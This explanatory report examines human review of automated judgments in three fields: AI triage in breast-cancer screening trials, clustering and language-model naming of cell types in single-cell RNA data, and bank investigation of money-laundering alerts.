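- Two people read each examination, as they do now.
- One person reads the examination, and AI then looks for cancers that the person may have missed.
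- AI first rates the likelihood of cancer. One person reads the examination if it is low and two if it is high, and all of them can see the AI's rating.

Human arbitrators settle disagreements about recall. In the triage group, examinations with a very high AI score go to arbitration whatever the readers think, so a single reader can't dismiss the software's strongest warnings. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) says that at least two people will make final decisions about cancer detection. This presumably refers to recalls, since one person can read a low-risk examination alone.

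Arbitration could offset part of the reduction in human readings. For 1,000 examinations, replacing the second reader with software reduces human readings from 2,000 to 1,000. If the software disagrees with the reader on 100 more examinations than a second person would, and two arbitrators look at each, they add 200 readings and the reduction falls from 50% to 40%. The researchers will therefore count arbitrations as well as readings. They will also record how long readers have been working, how many images they read in a batch and what each arrangement costs the National Health Service (NHS).

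The trial's main measures are cancer detection and recall. The researchers consider one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women a meaningful improvement, a figure based on MASAI, and will accept up to two additional recalls per 1,000. With about 220,000 women in each group, that means at least 220 more cancers found and at most 440 more women recalled.

Researchers should also learn some things from EDITH that they couldn't learn from MASAI. Each centre uses one AI tool, assigned at random, and a separate study near the end of the trial will compare the manufacturers' systems on the same images. The researchers plan to compare results by age, ethnicity, breast density and socioeconomic status. Women can opt out and have two people read their images without AI. The researchers will record how many opt out and any reasons they give, which will provide some direct evidence about trust.

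Enrolment in the trial is due to run until November 2028, and the main analysis will come before the interval cancers are known. British women usually attend screening every three years, so a full comparison of interval cancers is unlikely before late 2031. By then the manufacturers will probably have replaced the software that the trial tested, and updates can change its performance. In the Norwegian study, a newer version of Transpara gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%.

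### Leaving low-risk examinations unread

As long as a person reads every examination, AI can remove at most half of the human readings in a double-reading programme. Larger reductions require leaving some examinations to the software alone.

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested AI triage on 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) describes applying two methods to the same examinations. One was standard double reading. In the other, the software automatically labelled low-risk examinations normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support, according to OncoDaily's article of the same title. The trial's registration set the cutoff at a Transpara score of 7, so under the second method radiologists would read only examinations that scored higher.

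The software excluded about two-thirds of the examinations from human reading. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the cancer detection rate rose by 15% and the recall rate by nearly 15%. Precision stayed about the same because both rates rose by similar proportions. The additional cancers were found in the remaining third, which suggests that AI support or closer attention more than made up for any tumours missed in the unread examinations.

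Because every examination also had a standard double reading, no woman in the trial depended on the software alone. This made the trial easier to justify ethically and let researchers see which cancers the software had wrongly dismissed, if the radiologists had found them. A tumour that both methods missed would appear only later, as an interval cancer. The trial also couldn't show how women would respond to a result that no person had checked.

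Researchers in Norway simulated a similar arrangement using 30,724 past examinations. Yao and Chae's (2026) commentary on that study, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, reports that the arrangement could reduce human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In a programme that screens 10,000 women and finds 60 cancers, this would save about 14,000 readings and miss one or two cancers.

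Supporters can argue that radiologists could use the time from those 14,000 readings to study suspicious examinations for longer or see recalled women sooner, and that either might save more lives than leaving the examinations unread would lose. If radiologists read only a third of the examinations and those included nearly all the detectable cancers, tumours would also be about three times as common among the examinations they read. Supporters can add that it is unfair to expect the software to miss no cancers, because double reading misses some too.

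The main objection is that mistakes would be hard to detect. When radiologists read every examination, they soon find many of the tumours that the software scored too low. Without that reading, those tumours would be found only as interval cancers or at the next screening round. A random audit would help little. In the earlier example, eight of the 9,000 low-score examinations contained a detectable cancer, so an audit of 300 would have less than a one in four chance of including one. A lower cutoff would leave fewer cancers among the unread examinations and make them even harder to find by sampling.

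This matters most when something changes, such as the software version, the X-ray machines or the population attending. A programme could keep a full human reading at a few centres, or for a few weeks after each update, and compare the results. EDITH's researchers plan to develop a method for monitoring AI after a national rollout, which would be useful whether or not a person still reads every examination.

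### Savings under double and single reading

Arrangements that save labour in Europe can save none in the United States, or even add work, because one radiologist usually reads each examination there. The table compares the number of human readings per 1,000 examinations, excluding consensus and arbitration.

| Arrangement | Human readings | Change from double reading | Change from single reading |
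|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 2,000 | none | +100% |
| One radiologist | 1,000 | −50% | none |
| One radiologist, with AI as second reader | 1,000 | −50% | none |
| MASAI triage | 1,100 | −45% | +10% |
| Two-thirds unread, two radiologists for the rest | 667 | −67% | −33% |
| Two-thirds unread, one radiologist for the rest | 333 | −83% | −67% |

A US clinic that adopted MASAI's rules would have to pay for a second reading of a tenth of its examinations. It could reduce the number of readings only by leaving some examinations to software alone, but federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram.

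AI could still save time by making each reading faster, but the evidence for this is mixed at best. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an experiment in which AI support raised sensitivity from 83% to 86%, while the average reading took about two and a half minutes with or without it. With AI support, the radiologist has to consider the AI's marks as well as the images.

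In a single-reading programme, the main benefit of AI is likely to be finding more cancers. AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea's national programme, tested AI support for radiologists reading alone. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, with no significant change in recalls. That is one additional cancer for about every 1,450 women screened. If the software cost an illustrative $5 per examination, each additional cancer would cost about $7,250 to detect, with no labour savings to offset it. Fewer unnecessary recalls could offset some of the cost, and *Establishing the Evidence Needed for AI-driven Mammography Screening* (Milch and Lee, 2025) includes lower recall rates among the aims of AI in screening.

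The finances look better in Europe, where programmes already pay for a second reading. About 2.1 million women attend screening in the UK each year, which requires 4.2 million readings. MASAI's 44% reduction would save about 1.9 million of them. At one minute each, that is about 31,000 hours, or the work of 19 people at 1,600 hours a year. At two and a half minutes each, it is the work of nearly 50 people. The actual saving may be smaller, because triage removes second readings of the low-risk examinations, which are probably the quickest to read. The number of radiologists needed would also fall by less than 44%, because they still have to attend consensus meetings, examine recalled women and take tissue samples. Any increase in recalls would add to this work.

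In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes EDITH but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The NHS will change its screening process only if the trial shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as current practice, so most British examinations will still need two readers for the next few years.

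## Identifying cell types from clustered gene data

Software groups cells by gene activity, but people decide which groups are real cell types. Competent specialists can disagree, and they seldom find out who was right. In breast screening, by contrast, a tissue sample or a later tumour often shows whether the person who read the scan was right.

### From gene counts to named groups

Nearly all of a person's cells carry the same genes, but each type of cell uses a different selection of them. For example, liver cells heavily use the gene for albumin, a blood protein, while white blood cells do not. When a cell uses a gene, it copies the gene into molecules of RNA, and single-cell RNA sequencing counts these molecules in each cell. Biologists break a piece of tissue into loose cells and tag each cell's RNA to track which cell it came from.

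The result is a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. One example in *CellMaster* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 41,000 mouse liver cells and 2,000 genes, or 82 million counts.

Measurements of single genes are noisy, so software first finds sets of genes whose activity rises and falls together and replaces them with a few dozen combined scores (dimension reduction). It then links each cell to the cells with the most similar scores, perhaps its 20 nearest neighbours, to form a network. An algorithm such as Leiden divides the network into groups with many links inside them and few between them.

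For each group, the software searches for marker genes, which are more active in that group than in other cells. A person or a program then names the group from its markers. For instance, high activity of the gene Cd79a suggests B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies.

### How one setting changes the number of groups

The researcher has to choose a resolution, which controls how readily the algorithm splits cells into smaller groups. In a common version of Leiden, this works by comparing the links between two blocks of cells with the number expected by chance. If the blocks have K₁ and K₂ link ends, and the whole network has m links, chance would put about K₁K₂/2m links between them. With the resolution set at γ, the algorithm gains by merging the blocks when

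links between them > γ · K₁K₂ / 2m

Suppose a blood sample gives a network of 1,000 links with four blocks of white blood cells. Two are blocks of T cells with 610 link ends each, and two are blocks of B cells with 390 each.

| Blocks | Links between them | Expected by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two T-cell blocks | 100 | 186 | 0.54 |
| The two B-cell blocks | 100 | 76 | 1.31 |
| All T cells and all B cells | 20 | 476 | 0.04 |

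The algorithm merges two blocks if their ratio is above the resolution. At a resolution of 0.4, it finds two groups, T cells and B cells. At 0.8 it splits the T cells, giving three groups, and at 1.4 it also splits the B cells, giving four.

Suppose one T-cell block consists of helper cells, which direct other immune cells, and the other of killer cells, which destroy infected ones. Immunologists have long treated these as different types. The B cells are all of one type, but half were refrigerated overnight before processing, which changed their gene activity. The researcher should choose 0.8 and report three groups: helper T cells, killer T cells and B cells.

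The network would look the same if the B cells were of two real types and the fridge had affected the T cells. In that case no resolution would give the right groups, because any setting high enough to split the B cells would also split the T cells. Somebody would have to merge the T cell groups by hand.

Researchers commonly try several clustering settings. *Molecular and spatial analysis of tertiary lymphoid structures in Sjogren's syndrome* tried resolutions from 0.2 to 1.2, checked how stable the groups were, and clustered each broad type again to find subtypes. Stability helps guard against random splits, but the effects of storing a sample overnight in a fridge could also produce a very stable group.

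Some cell types have no natural boundary between them because cells mature gradually from one into the other. *Precursor central memory versus effector cell fate*, a study of T cells, used a clustering setting that captured small separate populations but tended to split continuous variation into too many groups.

A biologist can judge a doubtful group by checking whether its cells come from several donors or only one, and whether its markers are genes that damaged cells switch on. A group with the markers of two unrelated types may be pairs of cells that stuck together. Balderson, Piper and colleagues (2023), who developed software to replace some of this work, call this manual curation slow, error-prone and irreproducible.

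Researchers who cluster other kinds of data have to make similar checks. *OmicsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological data analysis, clustered written descriptions of the agents' failures into 15 groups. Its researchers set three groups aside because they didn't describe failures of the agents. Two consisted of tool outages, and the third combined attempts that ran out of time with attempts at a single task that used the wrong version of a genome.

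### Why no score settles the matter

It would be convenient to have a clustering method that needed no such choices. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method that groups items by the distances between them can have all three of these properties:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number, as in a change from inches to centimetres, leaves the groups unchanged.
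- Richness: every possible division of the items into groups is the answer for some set of distances.
- Consistency: moving items in the same group closer together, and items in different groups further apart, leaves the groups unchanged.

To prove this, suppose a method had all three properties. By richness, there is a set of distances, P, for which the method puts each cell in its own group, and another set, Q, for which it puts all the cells in one group. Multiplying every distance in Q by the same large enough number makes each one larger than the corresponding distance in P, and by scale invariance the method still returns one group. But moving every pair of cells in P further apart can produce the same enlarged distances. Since every pair in P was in different groups, consistency requires the method to keep all the cells separate, which is a contradiction.

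A method can avoid the contradiction by giving up one property, but this often leaves a choice to the researcher. For example, the researcher may have to set the number of groups in advance, which gives up richness, or the distance below which all cells are joined, which gives up scale invariance.

The theorem matters less in practice than its name suggests, because consistency is a questionable requirement. Suppose a method has put all T cells in one group. If the helper cells then became nearly identical to one another, and the killer cells did too, while the gap between the two kinds stayed the same, a biologist would want to split the group, but consistency requires the method to keep it together. The blogger ekernf01, who considers Kleinberg's conditions dubious, doesn't worry about the result in single-cell work. A more basic difficulty is that the distances between cells don't show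 why the cells differ.

Scores that judge a clustering from the data alone have the same limitation. A widely used one is the silhouette score. Let a be a cell's average distance to the other cells in its group, and b its average distance to the cells in the nearest other group. The cell's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is close to 1 when a cell is much nearer to its own group than to the other, about 0 when the two groups overlap, and negative when the cell is nearer to the other group. Researchers can average the score over all cells and choose the number of groups that gives the highest average.

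Suppose helper T cells are on average 2 units from one another, 3 from killer T cells and 10 from B cells. If the two kinds of T cell are separate groups, a helper cell's silhouette score is (3 − 2)/3, or 0.33. If equal numbers of both are in one group, the helper cell's average distance to the others in its group is about 2.5, and its score is (10 − 2.5)/10, or 0.75. Merging the two kinds raises the score, although the difference between helper and killer cells may be the reason for the study.

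Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, add that the score is higher for compact, round groups, a shape with no meaningful relationship to what cells do. They mainly examined a newer use of the score, judging how well software has combined data from different laboratories. On 584,944 healthy cells from the Human Lung Cell Atlas, which combines 14 datasets, the silhouette score for cell types was about the same for a crude combination as for the atlas's own. On a breast atlas, a version meant to detect leftover differences between samples ranked the worst combination highest. To check that real differences between cell types have survived, they recommend measures that compare clusters with existing cell-type labels, which usually come from people.

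### Testing groups with the data that formed them

When a researcher doubts a group and checks its marker genes, finding hundreds that differ significantly from another group doesn't show that the split is real. The algorithm formed the groups by separating cells with different gene counts. Testing the same counts again, which statisticians call double dipping, will find differences even among cells of a single type.

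Suppose the activity of one gene varies randomly along a bell curve across 500 cells, and an algorithm splits the cells into a high half and a low half. The average activity of the two halves will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. In an ordinary test, that is a difference of about 30 standard errors, when 2 is usually enough to count as significant.

*Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Neufeld, Gao and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem with 500 simulated cells and five genes. All the cells came from the same distribution, but after an algorithm split them into two groups, all five genes appeared to differ between the groups. Testing for differences between groups found in the same data is nonetheless common. *ClusterDE*, a preprint on the problem, quotes a warning in Seurat, a popular software package for this work, that its p-values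 "should be interpreted cautiously".

Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Synthetic Control Removes Spurious Discoveries from Double Dipping* that double dipping does no harm when two cell types are distinct and the clusters are accurate. It produces false markers when the algorithm has split a single type, which is when a checker most needs help. The checker sees a list of significant genes in both cases, so the list alone is poor evidence that the split is real.

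Holding back half of the cells for the test doesn't solve this, because the researcher still has to assign them to groups using those cells' own gene counts, as Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) point out in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. Their test instead calculates how often a difference this large would arise by chance among datasets that would have produced the same groups. It assumes that measurements follow a bell curve, and Neufeld and colleagues found that it gave too many false positives on simulated gene counts, even after the usual logarithmic transformation.

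Neufeld and colleagues split the molecules instead of the cells. In the simplest version, a coin toss assigns each molecule to one of two tables, so a count of 8 might become 5 and 3. Every cell appears in both tables. The researcher groups the cells using one table and tests genes using the other. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, the two tables are independent and the test is valid.

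Real gene counts often vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Later versions of the method can handle this, but only if the researcher knows how much the counts vary within each true group. *Running in circles* (Hivert, Agniel and colleagues, 2024) shows that this requirement is circular, because the researcher is clustering the cells to find out what the groups are.

Song and colleagues simulate cells of a single type as a control, keeping each gene's average and variation and the correlations between genes. They then run the same clustering and tests on the real and simulated data. A gene with a difference score of 40 in the real data and 5 in the simulated data is a credible marker, but if the simulated score is 38, the clustering procedure explains most of the difference. In their tests on data with only one cell type, their method was the only one of four that kept false discoveries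 under control.

Other tools test the groups directly. CHOIR trains classifiers to tell neighbouring groups apart and uses permutation tests to decide which groups are distinct. Gladstone Institutes announced it as a way to find rare cell types without creating false groups. DenAdel, Ramseier and colleagues (2025) add artificial genes to the data to guard against splitting the cells into too many groups.

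These corrections protect against chance differences, but the B cells from the fridge really differ from the others in gene activity, so even a perfect test would confirm that split. To trace the split to refrigeration, somebody has to know how the laboratory handled the samples.

### How well language models name the groups

Before language models, most automatic methods named cell types by comparing new cells with lists of known markers or with cells that people had already labelled. *scExtract* notes that methods that copy labels can't name a type missing from the labelled cells. A language model can use what it learned about genes and cells from its training text.

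In *Assessing GPT-4 for cell type annotation in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, Hou and Ji (2024) asked GPT-4 to name cell types from lists of marker genes, usually the top ten for each group of cells. The lists came from ten datasets covering five species. In most studies and tissues, GPT-4's names fully or partly matched the human labels for over 75% of cell types. A partial match means the right broad family, such as "fibroblast" for cells that people had labelled "stromal cells". GPT-4 did worse on subtypes and on groups of ten cells or fewer, and did poorly on B-cell lymphoma. When given the same genes again, it gave the same name 85% of the time. The queries cost no more than $0.10 in total, but Hou and Ji advised experts to check the names before using them.

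Later systems let the model search for evidence. *DeepSeq* (2025) combined GPT-4o with web search and matched 82.5% of human labels. *AICellType* (Cheng, Fang and colleagues) compared 79 language models on 1,130 datasets. The best overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a weighted accuracy of 76%. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the datasets and scoring rules differ.

CellMaster, a system by Wang and colleagues, proposes cell type names, chooses genes that would distinguish between them, examines the activity of those genes and revises the names. It averaged 0.602 on nine datasets, where a full match scored one point and a partial match scored half a point. That average could mean that about 60% of the names were right and the rest wrong, or that about 20% were exactly right and the rest only in the right family.

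An expert's help raised CellMaster's score by 0.115. The expert could make up to three one-sentence comments per round, such as "Explore additional immune subtypes". This is little work for the improvement, and the expert directs the search instead of approving or rejecting a queue of finished cell-type names.

Running more rounds without a person eventually made the results worse. On the mouse liver data, CellMaster's score rose to 0.607 by the fourth round and fell to 0.482 in the fifth. CellMaster had revisited groups it had already named and dropped Afp, a critical marker of immature liver cells, from its gene list. It then labelled a group of these immature cells as mature.

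A more common failure is a plausible name based on weak evidence. According to *MAT-Cell* (2026), models given a list of a group's highly active genes often justify the name with familiar genes that are also active in many other cell types. A person who checks only whether the explanation sounds reasonable will miss this error. *OmicsBench* reports a related failure in agents asked for the few genes that set each group apart. The agents took the same number of top-ranked genes from every group, so most of the genes they listed did not belong in the answer. *CellTypeAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduced invented evidence by checking the model's answers against biological databases.

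Most of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models probably name groups better. But the tests leave out much of the difficulty. Hou and Ji mostly took their marker genes from groups that people had already defined and labelled, and Wang and colleagues took their clusters from the original studies. *Benchmarking cell type annotation in spatial transcriptomics*, which tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, formed new clusters but chose a resolution that gave about as many groups as the human labels, a target that a biologist with new tissue doesn't have.

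### When the human labels may be wrong

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with earlier human labels. Some of those labels may be wrong, as with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' original injury codes, but cell types have no official manual that defines the right answer. In some disagreements, the evidence favours the model's label. Where people had written "stromal cells", GPT-4 often gave the narrower name "fibroblasts" or "osteoblasts". Hou and Ji found that these cells' collagen genes supported the narrower names, although these answers scored only half a point.

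High agreement can also be misleading. GPT-4 may have read some of the published labels during training, so Hou and Ji urge caution about datasets published before September 2021. As with the injury codes, a program can score well by reproducing mistakes in the labels it learned from. The review *Applications of AI to single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* adds that many reported accuracies of 80–90% come from splitting one dataset into training and test halves, which makes the task easier than labelling a new one.

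Human-made references can also disagree. *A Single-Nucleus Transcriptomic Atlas of the Mouse Lumbar Spinal Cord* labelled the same cells with two published references. Most cell populations each fell within a single cluster under one reference but were spread over several under the other. The study kept the more consistent reference, which is a reasonable practical choice, but a reference and a clustering can agree because both place a boundary in the same wrong position.

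### Expert review and laboratory confirmation

In an ordinary study, the biologists who collected the data usually check the cell type labels themselves. For *Single-Cell Pan-Cancer Atlas Reveals GPR171 as a Candidate Marker*, software assigned the labels, and researchers inspected the marker genes and corrected labels that didn't fit. Some teams set an explicit rule. *Single-cell RNA sequencing of the post–spinal cord injury dorsal root ganglia*, a study of monkeys, required markers to be active in more than 60% of a group's cells and fewer than 40% of other cells. Such a rule makes the check easier to repeat, but somebody still has to decide which cell type the markers indicate.

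Large atlases need specialists because they combine studies that labelled cells with different names and levels of detail. For the Human Lung Cell Atlas, lung experts relabelled the combined cells, using the original studies' labels as evidence. When experts disagree about a group, they can compare its markers with published work, look for the group in other donors or divide it further. If they still disagree, they can use a broader name that everyone accepts, such as "T cell", or mark the group as unresolved. A broad name avoids a false claim, but it may hide a subtype that another researcher is looking for.

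An atlas of the whole mouse brain published in 2023 has about 5,300 clusters. At half an hour per cluster, one specialist would need about 2,650 hours, or more than a year and a half of work, to review them all once, and few people know every region of the brain. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Brain Cell Type Resource Created by Large Language Models*, therefore combine AI agents with annotation by the research community.

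New experiments provide the strongest evidence of a group's cell type, because experts can agree and still be wrong. Biologists can stain intact tissue for the group's markers and see whether individual cells carry the predicted combination. This also helps rule out changes that occurred when the laboratory broke the tissue apart. They can sort living cells by their surface proteins and test what each kind does, for example whether supposed killer T cells destroy infected cells. If a group seems to be a stage between two types, biologists can label its cells genetically and track what those cells become.

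Ionocytes, which are rare airway cells, are an example of a cluster that gained experimental support. In 2018, two teams that had clustered airway cells reported a small group with unusually high activity of CFTR, the gene that is faulty in cystic fibrosis. *IL-13 induces loss of CFTR in ionocytes* later found that IL-13, an immune signal, made ionocytes lose CFTR and reduced how much fluid the airway lining absorbed. Such experiments can take months or years for one cell type, so a laboratory has to choose which clusters to test.

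## Investigating bank alerts for money laundering

Money launderers move criminal proceeds through accounts and businesses until the money appears to have a lawful source. Banks use software to flag signs of this, and their staff decide which alerts to report to the authorities. These investigators work mostly from records and seldom learn whether a flagged customer committed a crime, whereas biologists can test a doubtful cell type with a new experiment.

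Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 (BSA), banks in the United States send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect money laundering, or if the transaction is unusual and the bank can find no reasonable explanation for it. Financial institutions filed 4.7 million of these reports in fiscal year 2024, or about 12,870 a day, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

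### From an alert to a report

Suppose a landscaping firm usually deposits about $15,000 a month, mostly in cheques, but one month deposits $70,000 in cash and wires $65,000 to a company abroad. The bank's software may flag this because it matches a fixed rule about cash deposits followed by foreign transfers, or because it differs from the firm's own history and that of similar firms. The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, describes both kinds of system.

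A first-level analyst can then close the alert as harmless, keep watching the account or escalate the alert (*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, 2026). The analyst looks in the customer's file for facts that the software may not have used, such as who owns the firm, what its owners said when they opened the account and how earlier alerts ended. An inheritance or the sale of a property can explain a sudden large deposit. The landscaper's file contains no explanation, so the analyst escalates the alert.

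A second-level investigator searches news reports, subscription databases and the firm's other accounts, and may also contact the customer. US regulators confirmed in a September 2026 statement that banks may ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). If the foreign company is two months old and sells phones, and the landscaper says the payment was for mowers but has no invoice, the investigator writes up the findings and recommends filing a report.

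A person or committee with the authority to file, often in the compliance department, decides whether to submit a suspicious activity report. Small banks may give several of these steps to one employee. The examiners' manual calls the filing decision "an inherently subjective judgment". The bank doesn't have to prove a crime, which is the job of law enforcement. It has 30 days to file, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect, counted from when it finds grounds for suspicion rather than from when the software raises the alert.

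The bank is not allowed to tell the landscaper about the report. A customer reported by mistake therefore can't appeal, and federal law protects the bank from being sued over the report. But a bank can be fined for failing to report, so whoever makes the final decision has good reason to file when in doubt.

### Why a good detector raises mostly false alerts

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 transactions, of which 100 are illicit. A detector that catches 90% of the illicit ones and flags 0.5% of the rest raises about 5,090 alerts. Only 90 of these are correct, a precision of 1.8%. Precision is low because there are almost 10,000 legitimate transactions for every illicit one, so flagging even 0.5% of them produces far more false alerts than true ones.

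Each level of review improves these odds. The table assumes that reviewers at each level pass on 80% of the illicit transactions they see and 5% of the legitimate ones.

| Stage | Illicit | Honest | Share illicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transactions | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Alerts | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Escalated by first-level analysts | 72 | 250 | 22% |
| Reported after second-level investigation | 58 | 13 | 82% |

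The bank misses some crimes in exchange for this precision. The software missed 10 illicit transactions, and the reviewers dismissed another 32. Reviewers may do worse in practice, because people tend to miss targets they rarely see. A launderer with a convincing false invoice may also fool both levels.

Catching more of the illicit transactions would barely change the workload. Even if the detector caught all 100, only 2.0% of its alerts would be correct. Halving the false alarm rate would raise that share to 3.5% and remove nearly half of the alerts. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector would have to flag no more than about one in 11,000 legitimate transactions.

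### Where the 90–95% figure comes from

Software vendors often say that 90–95% of money-laundering alerts are false. Furst's guest post for a vendor, *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, attributes the figure to the consultancy PwC. An earlier survey by ACAMS (2010), a professional association for anti-money-laundering staff, found that fewer than 10% of alerts typically led to investigations. Microsoft later put the share of false alerts at 95–98%.

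*Getting to Effectiveness*, a Bank Policy Institute survey of 19 banks, is the best available evidence. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, which suggests that about 96% of alerts led to no report. This estimate is rough, because several alerts can lead to one report and some reports begin with a tip from an employee. The institute represents large banks, which want lighter reporting rules, and the data are nine years old.

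These sources measure different things. An alert may lead to no investigation, an investigation may lead to no report, and a customer named in a report may be innocent. It is reasonable to say that about 95% of alerts at large US banks in 2017 led to no report, but nobody knows what share of alerts concern honest customers.

Comparisons with newer software can be misleading for a similar reason. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) contrasts a machine-learning system that had "false positives below 3%" with rule-based systems at over 95%. The 3% could be a share of alerts, which would be a very large improvement, or a share of honest transactions, in which case the system would raise about 30,000 false alerts in the example above and 99.7% of its alerts would be wrong.

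### Why banks seldom learn which alerts were right

According to the American Bankers Association, a bank typically "hears nothing more" after it files a report. Among the surveyed banks that kept records, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. If that rate applied to all 640,000 reports, about one alert in 625 led to a follow-up.

The other reports may still have been useful, because officials can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. More than 87% of the cases that the tax agency's criminal investigators recommended for prosecution over two years had a related BSA filing. But this figure doesn't show whether the filing started the case, or which of a bank's reports helped. FinCEN has also advertised an "effectiveness" of over 90%, which the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, traced to a survey of officials on whether they valued the data.

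Without data on outcomes, reviewers judge suspicious activity reports (SARs) by what they can see at filing. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* lists clear writing, correctly ticked boxes and a full account of who did what, where and why. A report can meet all of these criteria even if the customer is innocent.

This limits what software can learn. A model trained on investigators' past decisions copies their mistakes, as with the injury codes. It learns even less from transactions that nobody flagged, since the bank has to treat them as honest. Human judgment remains important here partly because the bank has no better standard for testing a replacement.

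The American Bankers Association is working with the tax agency's investigators on a pilot project to give banks more feedback. Police inquiries also help a little, because if the police ask about an account that was never flagged, the bank can investigate why the software missed it.

### Sampling just below the threshold

A random audit is a poor way to find missed laundering. In the example, the detector missed 10 illicit transactions among the roughly 995,000 it didn't flag, so a random sample of 300 would have a 0.3% chance of including one. Banks instead sample transactions that almost triggered an alert. If five of the 10 are among the 5,000 transactions that scored just below the threshold, a sample of 300 from that group has about a 27% chance of including at least one.

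Investigators review these transactions as if they were alerts. If hardly any deserve a report, the threshold is probably low enough. If many do, the bank should lower it. The method can't find the other five, which the software scored as ordinary. The method also relies on the same investigators' judgment of what is suspicious.

The U.S. Bank case shows that the method can be informative but achieves little if managers ignore the results. According to the law firm Paul Weiss (2018), from April 2004 the bank set its software to produce a fixed number of certain alerts each month instead of using a threshold based on risk. Steptoe's *FinCEN Penalizes Compliance Officer for Anti-Money Laundering Failures* says that managers capped the alerts to justify hiring fewer staff. The Justice Department found that the bank had only 32 investigators even when its assets exceeded $340 billion.

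From 2007 to April 2012, bank staff tested samples of transactions that fell below the caps. According to Ncontracts, a compliance vendor summarising FinCEN's findings, 30–80% of the transactions reviewed in these tests would have required a report. That is many times the roughly 4% of alerts that led to reports in the 2017 survey. The bank kept the caps and stopped the testing. FinCEN (2018) concluded that the bank had wilfully violated the law.

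The FFIEC examiners' manual now warns that banks should not set the number of alerts "solely to meet existing staffing levels". Regulators expect a bank with too many alerts to consider hiring, although Wang and Rachev's advice to raise the threshold as the queue grows makes sense for a manager with a fixed team.

### Machine learning and AI agents

Research on monitoring with machine learning is well ahead of its use. The review *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) says that replacing rules with machine learning is more an aspiration than a reality, and that monitoring still depends on human analysts.

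*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) estimates how switching from rules to a learned model could affect staffing. At one hypothetical transaction volume, the model would raise about 255 alerts a day. If each took 20 minutes to review and analysts spent six hours a day on alerts, about 14 analysts could review them all. The rules used for comparison would raise about 533,000 alerts a day and require nearly 30,000 analysts. No bank would run such rules, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit. According to the study, the model is also better at picking out the likeliest cases than at finding most laundering.

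*Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) proposes combining the two approaches by running a learned model on the alerts that simpler rules produce. The model can run in periodic batches because banks have weeks to file reports. The paper keeps people validating alerts, warning that heavy automation could increase a bank's risk of fines.

AI agents mainly help with research and writing. First National Bank of Omaha says that agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). Verafin, the vendor, claims the 50% saving only for sanctions alerts and extra checks on higher-risk customers. Sanctions alerts are well suited to automation because they often involve comparing a customer's name and details with a list. Their median true-match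 rate was 0.00004% in the 2017 survey.

Time savings also don't show whether investigators decide as well with the agent as without it. If the agent leaves a worrying news story out of the file, the investigator may finish sooner but wrongly close the alert. To measure this, a bank could have a second investigator research some of the same alerts without the agent.

Agents can also draft the reports, which could save banks a lot of time. A Bank Policy Institute survey put the average time per report at 21.41 hours, about ten times FinCEN's estimate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*. But banks may file more reports if each one takes less time. In Thomson Reuters' *AI-driven SARs*, a specialist named Richards predicts that agents will bring more reports but "not necessarily better" ones. Law enforcement investigators would then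 have to do some of the sorting that banks had avoided.

### What US supervisors require

Regulators already let software file reports of one crime, structuring, without a person investigating first. Structuring means splitting cash into smaller amounts to avoid the report that banks must file on cash transactions of more than $10,000. In *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, agreed that a bank could file structuring reports "based solely on an alert".

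Under the conditions of the permission, people must investigate if the customer was the subject of an earlier report, if there are other kinds of alert, or if a new alert follows within 90 days. Staff must also check a sample of the automatic reports. The OCC reasoned that a series of cash deposits just under the limit can itself be grounds for suspicion. The landscaper's foreign transfer is different because the rule for unexplained transactions requires the bank to examine "the available facts, including the background and possible purpose".

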